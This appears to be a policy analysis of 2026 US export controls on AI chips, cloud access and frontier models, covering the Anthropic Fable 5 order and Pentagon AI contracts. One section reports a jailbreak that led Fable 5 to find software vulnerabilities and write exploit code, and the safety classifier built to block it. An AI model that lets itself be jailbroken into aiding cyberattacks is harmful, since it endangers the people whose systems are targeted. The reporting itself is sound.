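The November rule replaces limits on countries with a limit on customers. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the chips' combined TPP score. This applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close allies. Restricted-country companies are those that suppliers already needed a licence to sell to, chiefly Chinese firms and their foreign subsidiaries.

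BIS decides these applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions. Sales of the same chips to Chinese companies usually face a presumption of denial, so BIS is more open to renting than to selling.

The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a company from a restricted country, and the word "for" widens it considerably. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a Singaporean contractor rent the computing power.

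The rule is meant to keep American computing power from Chinese developers, but it does not cover data centres in the United States. The National Law Review points out that a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia is outside the new section, because those chips have never been exported. Other laws may still apply, and American authorities can inspect a site in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor.

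### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to restricted-country companies without a licence, because each H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and the limit is a total of 12,000,000. The National Law Review's estimates show that the limit allows fewer of the newer chips.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
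| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new figure. However, the old figure counted shipments, while the new one counts the computing power that restricted-country companies can access at any one time.

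A rough calculation shows how much training the threshold permits. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 757 chips perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, or 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 90 days. The chips would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could at best halve the time.

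An allowance of 757 H100s is too small to train a frontier model of 2026, but it is still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, the basis for R1, took about 2.8 million H800 hours, not counting earlier experiments. If each H100 ran at about the same speed as an H800, the 757 chips could repeat that run in roughly five months. They could also be used to fine-tune existing models, run experiments or serve a finished model to many customers.

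A company might try to collect several allowances by renting from several sites. The rule partly prevents this by adding together "linked data centres", meaning physically or digitally connected sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A cloud provider therefore can't count one large cluster as ten small ones. Renting from ten unrelated providers is harder to detect. That arrangement would work poorly for training one large model, which needs its chips in constant communication, but it would be workable for running a finished model, because each site can serve its own users.

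### Duties that continue after installation

This rule applies to chips for as long as they are in use, whereas export controls traditionally concentrate on the moment of shipment. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Whoever holds the hardware at the time must obtain the licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers of this duty in writing.

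Data centres that already served restricted-country companies above the threshold have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

Suppliers must also find out who their customers' customers are. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a chip seller must get the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether any customer is directly or indirectly Chinese-owned or Chinese-controlled. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives Nvidia and the server makers a strong reason to demand customer lists that data centres have until now kept confidential.

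The rule has one exclusion, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and video apps do. The system must serve only that purpose, and anything that generates text, images or software is ineligible. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the exclusion conflicts with the rule's preamble, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. The exclusion would also be hard to police, since the same chips can rank videos and train language models, and only someone with access to the operator's records would notice the switch.

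### Five countries, the Emirates and the foundries

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. BIS decides applications case by case, considering how good the country's export controls are and how far its government cooperates. The Commerce Department can add to the list, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export status.

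Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. BIS presumably trusts American firms more and can punish them more easily. The exemption also helps them win business in five growing markets.

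In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured export group, citing the country's military partnership with the United States, but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, as Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* describes. Approved parties that BIS lists by name can receive the chips without a licence. The licence requirement in the November rule, which Holland & Knight present as new, in substance continues the July arrangement. American ownership brings no automatic exemption, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises that even the local subsidiaries of US AI companies may want to apply for a place on the list of approved parties.

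The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own chip and have a foreign foundry make it. If a chip's designer is based in China, the five countries or certain other places, or has a parent company there, the foundry can no longer use evidence about the chip itself to rebut the presumption that it is a controlled data-centre chip. Instead, the designer generally needs to be recognised by BIS. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption in Israel, where designers cannot use one of the two forms of recognition and must already hold the other.

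### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", but renting out computing power looks more like a service. BIS took that view for years and supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, but it has not become law. Critics can fairly ask why BIS needed the bill in January if it could act without it in November.

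BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and does not claim to regulate cloud services in general. It argues that the chip remains an item under American law, that the government has long attached conditions to what foreign buyers do with such items, and that a change to a forbidden use counts as a transfer. This argument is fairly convincing for new shipments, where the exporter knows in advance what the chips are for. It is weaker for chips that have stayed in the same racks under the same owner for two years and have only gained a new remote customer. BIS's support for the bill does not settle whether it already has this power, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

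Since 2023 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. Many companies were more surprised by BIS's new claim that this requirement has always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company bought them, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Because the remote-use test depends on the customer's share of computing power, a small data centre rented mostly to one Chinese firm could fall under the requirement even if it is far below 12,000,000 TPP.

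Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The claims also fit poorly with the guidance of May 2026, in which BIS (2026) told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their current use of the chips if they were otherwise complying with the regulations. A company accused of an old violation could argue that it had no fair warning. Because court review of BIS's rules is limited, it might have to wait for an enforcement case to make that argument.

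### Politics and enforcement

BIS issued the rule without prior public comment and will accept comments until 19 January 2027. It named the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's real authors. The Treasury seems to have led the effort. Politico reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed the rule through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The timing also suggests a more immediate cause, since the rule appeared days after Jensen Huang left Nvidia, amid scrutiny of Megaspeed, a customer with a reported $12 billion of chip deals. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that some of those chips may have reached China. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Huang.

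John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of having done too little to keep advanced chips from China. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. It could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire as scheduled that month. But when Xi Jinping received Donald Trump in Shenzhen a few days later, both men stressed their friendship. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thought that Beijing attributed the rule to divisions within the administration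 and had good reason to keep Trump on its side.

Those divisions are one reason to doubt how firmly the United States will enforce the rule. BIS has to enforce a policy that other departments wrote, and a president who values his relationship with Xi could weaken it by granting licences generously, without changing the text. Enforcement is also difficult in practice because customs officers can count shipped chips but can't see who uses them remotely. BIS will depend largely on data centres' own records, and a determined customer can hide behind resellers and shell companies.

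The rule's main leverage is the supply of future chips. That should work well against a large operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation, but badly against one that already has all the chips it wants, where help from host governments would matter more. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule was still in force at the beginning of December, but it was too early to tell whether Chinese companies had lost much computing power.

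### What US firms with foreign sites have to do

American ownership exempts a data centre from the licence requirement for the five countries, but not from the limit on restricted-country customers. A US cloud company can ship 20,000 H100s to its own site in Singapore without a licence and only has to file monthly reports. It does need a licence if it then rents 1,000 of them to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, and the same would be true if the chips were in Frankfurt.

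Katten advises operators to screen customers for restricted-country ownership, track how much computing power each customer group receives across linked sites, and write contracts that ban resale and let the operator audit customers and suspend service. It also recommends that lenders add export-control checks, since a data centre that loses its largest tenant may not be able to repay its debts.

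Because the rule covers providing models to a restricted-country company, an American laboratory that runs its model on chips in Europe or Asia may also have to consider who buys access to it. The threshold suits customers who rent whole servers, but it is much harder to apply to those who send questions to a shared model, because the same chips serve thousands of customers at once and none has a set number of chips to itself. Until BIS explains how to count such use, the cautious course is to serve Chinese-owned customers from data centres in the United States, or not at all.

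## Export controls on the models themselves

Controls on chips and data centres affect AI models only indirectly, by limiting who can train and run them. The United States has also tried to control the models directly. In January 2025 it published a rule on model weights, which it never enforced. In June 2026 it sent a private letter to one company, after which two of the world's most capable models went offline for all users.

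### The control on closed weights

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the American control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A company could work this out before training, which made the rule easy to apply. But the number of operations did not measure how dangerous a model was, since a developer with better methods could build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

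Open-weight models were exempt, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A firm that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could therefore, in principle, have published them worldwide without a licence.

The control extended well beyond American companies. Under BIS (2025), weights produced abroad came under American rules if the data centre ran on controlled chips, and they stayed under those rules after fine-tuning or compression. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia hardware would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian partner. Companies based in the 18 favoured countries could receive weights without a licence, on conditions that included secure storage if the recipient's site was outside those countries. American cloud providers would also have had to watch for foreign customers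 who trained a model in the United States and might then take the weights home.

Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule on remote access removed ECCN 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights. The entry was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, though unenforced, but the Commerce Department used other powers when it acted against Anthropic.

### The order of 12 June 2026

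Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. The model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against such use. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

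Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the release. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter's main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its older models running.

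More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted by Reddie (2026), in which he found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Those partners no longer needed a licence for it, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained under the order. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 took longer to restore because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its remaining Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

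### An "is informed" letter

Lutnick used a standard export control tool in an unusual way. BIS can write to a single company requiring a licence for certain exports, which takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular buyers in China. The letters are confidential and often precede a public rule. The department had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that had needed no licence the day before.

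According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also let BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A model that can find unknown software flaws would interest such users, so the second ground had some basis. But that ground covers only particular countries, and the order also applied to people elsewhere, such as a lawyer in Canada.

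The harder legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's case strongest for the weights, which are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. It might also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

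The government could instead argue that the model's answers are the export. The EAR define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The argument has some force, because a model can give a user working attack code. But it does not fit the letter, in which Lutnick named the models rather than any class of answers and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build.

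The remaining question is whether access to a model is itself an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets a reply, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code.

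The Commerce Department's best answer is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. If access lets a rival copy the model's abilities, it may amount to handing over some of the technology. The essay replies with an analogy from ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner object code inside the United States therefore does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is persuasive, but distillation can be automated, so the labour involved may not be a safe basis for the distinction.

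Anthropic might have had its own defence, because the EAR exempt software that is widely available to the public. The essay calls this defence plausible, but it looks weaker than that, since the public could use Fable without being able to obtain a copy. The Treasury's sanctions powers were not an easy alternative for the government either. They cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", a category that might include what a model writes.

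Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing that it exceeded the Commerce Department's powers, as The Next Web (2026) and Mondaq report. The case could have settled some of these questions, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to set aside. When BIS regulated remote access in November, it avoided the question of whether access is an export by attaching its conditions to the chips.

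### How a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick's order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking connections from other countries, as online companies often do. Since permanent residents were exempt, it would have had to distinguish a Brazilian with a green card from one on a student visa. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, the order took effect immediately, and a mistake could have been a crime.

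Business customers made the problem worse because many of them connect to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. An American software company might build Fable 5 into a product used by thousands of people unknown to Anthropic. The National Law Review points out that any internal tool, automated agent or sales platform that passes requests to a controlled model could cause a deemed export if a foreign employee or contractor uses it, even indirectly. It advises companies to trace every way their systems might call such a model, including through settings that switch automatically to the newest version.

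With several months' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have collected passports and required its business customers to do the same. Banks already check identities this way. But many customers would have refused, and companies with international staff might have found it simpler to buy another model.

The order therefore hurt Americans as much as anyone, though it was not meant to restrict them. An article from the think tank CEPA points out that it also took a tool away from people who defend computer systems, and describes anger in Europe. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* focuses more on the long-term harm, because buyers who have lost access once have a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere, even inferior ones.

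### What was wrong with Fable 5

Both sides agree that the dispute began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards) that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

Rozenshtein recounts the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI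 models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's reaction to the concerns.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. The company said that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak, and that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

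Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after the controls were lifted. It reported that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

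If these tests are right, the case for the order was weak, because a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker who can get the same help from a weaker model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the examples in Amazon's report. The government has published no evidence that the technique could do more. Anthropic did not address, in either of its statements, the claim that it refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Reuters' source said the administration contacted Anthropic on the same Friday as the letter. If that was the first contact, the company had a few hours at most to respond.

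Some people suspected that hostility to Anthropic motivated the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. Hostility may still explain why OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got a letter threatening prosecution, but officials seem to have been worried about more than one company.

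### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. The company worked with the government on it and says it stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

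In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the passage. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments:

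- It will give chosen government partners earlier and wider access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. Its engineers will work alongside the government's testers.
- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let it test the new safeguards, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
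- It will set up teams for joint research and reserve a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Part of this continues nearly two years of testing arrangements with the government. The commitment on future models goes further, because Lutnick obtained it by withdrawing an order whose legal basis was disputed. He could send another letter if Anthropic broke that commitment.

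Anthropic had strong reasons to settle even if it thought it was right. Fortune (2026) notes that the company, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, had filed for a share listing and was trying to go public before OpenAI. Few investors would ignore the risk that the government might switch off the company's best products without warning. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of which side was right about the jailbreak.

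Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have given both sides more precise terms for their dispute in June. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first measure, which is a sensible one even though that result favours the company.

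Anthropic supported government control in principle, saying on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier, with protection against political favouritism. Mondaq suggests that BIS could publish a temporary entry on the control list describing the abilities that concern it, so that every developer would know the limit in advance. This would be a modest improvement and would need no new statute.

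### GPT-5.6 and who chooses the customers

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but postponed the full public launch. It had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases".

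Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the testing but not the vetting of customers. Extensive safety tests were "not a bad idea", he wrote, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The objection is serious because a government that approves individual customers decides which companies get a better tool than their competitors, and it can favour its friends. Testing judges the product, and the result can be the same for everyone. The government could reply that a short list of trusted users lets defenders fix their systems before attackers get the same model. That was also Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos 5, with the main difference that the company drew up the list itself.

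OpenAI presented its delay as part of a voluntary scheme for cooperation on new models, which an executive order had set up on 2 June. The delay involved no licence and no publicly known threat of prosecution. But two weeks after the order against Anthropic, any developer could see what might happen if it refused to cooperate.

OpenAI's announcement and Lutnick's terms for Anthropic both referred to later models, but neither company had a published procedure to rely on. On 23 July, Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States still had no trusted, standard way to assess a frontier model's risks and no proportionate remedies when it found a problem. The removal of ECCN 4E091 in November then left the control list without an entry specific to model weights.

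### The comparison with cryptography

The United States had previously controlled exports of strong encryption software. It listed these programs as munitions, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department, until President Clinton moved most of them to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all within days. American companies therefore sold weaker encryption abroad than at home, while foreign programmers wrote strong encryption of their own.

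Some programmers challenged the controls as a restriction on speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that source code can be protected expression, because programmers use it to communicate ideas to one another. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials could refuse permission without clear standards or prompt review by a court. The ruling is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rehear it. A law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online brought a similar challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court in Cincinnati also held that the First Amendment protects source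 code, but left open whether the controls might still be justified.

The comparison works best for open weights, because a researcher who publishes a model is sharing work with others, as Bernstein wanted to. But nobody can read a trillion numbers as a programmer reads source code, so a court might see weights as closer to a machine than to a text. The comparison is much weaker for a closed model such as Fable 5, because Anthropic had published nothing that a reader could study and was selling access to a system on its own servers. Legion LegalTech tried to overcome this weakness by arguing that Fable and its output are informational materials.

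Bernstein's complaint about unlimited discretion fits the June 2026 restriction fairly well, because Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no standard it could meet and no end date. Whether the Constitution forbids this depends on whether using a model counts as speech, but it is a poor way to run a licensing system in either case.

The government can control exports of frontier models more easily than it could control encryption software. An encryption program was short enough to print in a book, and a competent mathematician abroad could write another. A frontier model takes thousands of controlled chips to train, and its owner can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did. But the government keeps this advantage only while foreign models are clearly worse. Kimi K2.7's success in Anthropic's tests suggests that a Chinese substitute already existed for some of the work at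 issue in June.

### Limits that firms set themselves

American developers had been turning foreign customers away before any rule required it. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported places such as China. The ban applied wherever the customer operated, so a Chinese group could no longer use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to improve competing models.

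Anthropic's ban is much easier to enforce than Lutnick's order was, because it depends on who owns the customer rather than on the nationality of each employee. A supplier can check ownership in company records when it opens an account. A Chinese engineer at a German carmaker could still use Claude under Anthropic's ban, but could not have used Fable 5 under the June order. A determined company can get around the ban by buying access through a reseller or opening accounts in other people's names.

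Distillation is one of the main reasons firms care about export controls on models. A developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers, which does not require the original weights and costs far less than discovering how to produce those answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in January 2025, and Anthropic has repeatedly made similar complaints about Chinese laboratories. American developers regard distillation as a breach of their terms and a way around the chip controls. Their critics reply that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and that learning from a competitor's product is an old practice. Outsiders also struggle to prove how much one model was derived from another, because developers share methods and train on much of the same public text, some of it generated by other models.

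These complaints are awkward for the companies. When Anthropic argues that a rival can extract a model's abilities by asking it questions, it strengthens the Commerce Department's argument that letting a foreigner ask questions is an export.

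## How AI firms sell to armed forces

Before an American officer can use a commercial AI model at work, the Pentagon needs a contract that covers the model, and the model has to run on a system authorised to hold the officer's data. An AI firm can arrange both itself or sell through a company that already has them. Its choice affects how much say it keeps over the model's use, which Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about in early 2026.

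### Contracts and resale

In 2025 the Pentagon dealt directly with frontier AI firms mainly through prototype "other transaction" agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding agreements that fund research and prototypes without the full set of regulations that govern ordinary contracts. OpenAI's agreement exempts it from the government's cost accounting standards, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. The exemption removes some of the paperwork that has kept commercial firms away from defence work. If a firm wins such an agreement in a competition and completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can give it a production contract without another competition.

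A framework contract sets prices and terms for many agencies at once, so each can place orders without negotiating its own contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, runs one such programme, OneGov. Through it, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Such a low price gets staff used to a product before the firm charges a commercial price for it. In September 2026, GSA announced a deal with OpenAI under which agencies pay discounted prices based on usage.

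The third route is resale. Anthropic integrated Claude with the software of Palantir, a data analytics company that already had approval for classified work. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), this is why Claude was widely used at the Pentagon in March 2026, when models from Google, OpenAI and xAI had not yet reached classified systems. Resale spares the AI firm from building its own classified hosting, but the firm then has to rely on the reseller to pass on its terms and report how people use the model.

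Many military users use AI models through other software. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed several examples, including an Army workspace run by the company Ask Sage, the data platform Advana, and the Maven Smart System, which helps find and select targets.

### Security authorisation and government versions

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems into "Impact Levels" according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5, the highest for unclassified data, covers sensitive non-public material, and Level 6 covers information classified as secret. An authorisation shows that the system protects its data well enough, not that the model's answers are reliable.

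An analyst working with secret intelligence cannot use a model at Level 5 until someone installs it on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use technology from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, on its classified networks (Associated Press, *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, 2026). The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists Oracle as an eighth company. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or hosting, so the Pentagon has fewer frontier models to choose from than there are companies on the list.

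Several developers sell government versions of their models, such as Claude Gov, Gemini for Government and ChatGPT Mil. Some may be the public model on separate servers, while others were trained differently. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refused less often when handling classified material.

### The awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. The firms were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering questions, for combat, intelligence and office work.

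A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay, and it often pays far less. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award. The official notice on the Pentagon's website lists $1,999,998 for Google. The Pentagon committed the same sum to Anthropic, according to HigherGov, and to the fourth recipient, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). The notice lists the fourth recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, while the CDAO's announcement names xAI. Each firm's initial commitment was about 1 per cent of its ceiling.

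OpenAI's entry had hardly changed by 31 March 2026. HigherGov shows that an amendment had extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar. HigherGov lists $3.5 million in committed money for a much less publicised agreement that OpenAI signed with US Cyber Command in October 2025, more than it lists for the amended agreement. These records leave out sales through Palantir and cloud companies, and OpenAI's entry predates the May agreements for classified networks. The firms' total military revenue may therefore be much larger than the records show, but the $200 million awards are poor evidence of it.

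Even the full $200 million ceiling would have been small for these companies. OpenAI had annualised sales of more than $10 billion when it won its award, so the ceiling was less than 2 per cent of that. In February 2026 Fortune put Anthropic's expected revenue for the year at $18 billion or more, enough to earn the initial $2 million in about an hour. The awards mattered more to the firms as a way into classified work and possible production contracts.

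Through a freedom of information lawsuit, The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, of the four firms' contracts and amendments. They show that the Pentagon was also buying advice. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the firms had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of upcoming models, including their own. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubted that the firms were as skilled at forecasting as the contracts implied. The firms know more than anyone else about their own upcoming models, but they also have a commercial interest in how the Pentagon sees those models.

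### GenAI.mil

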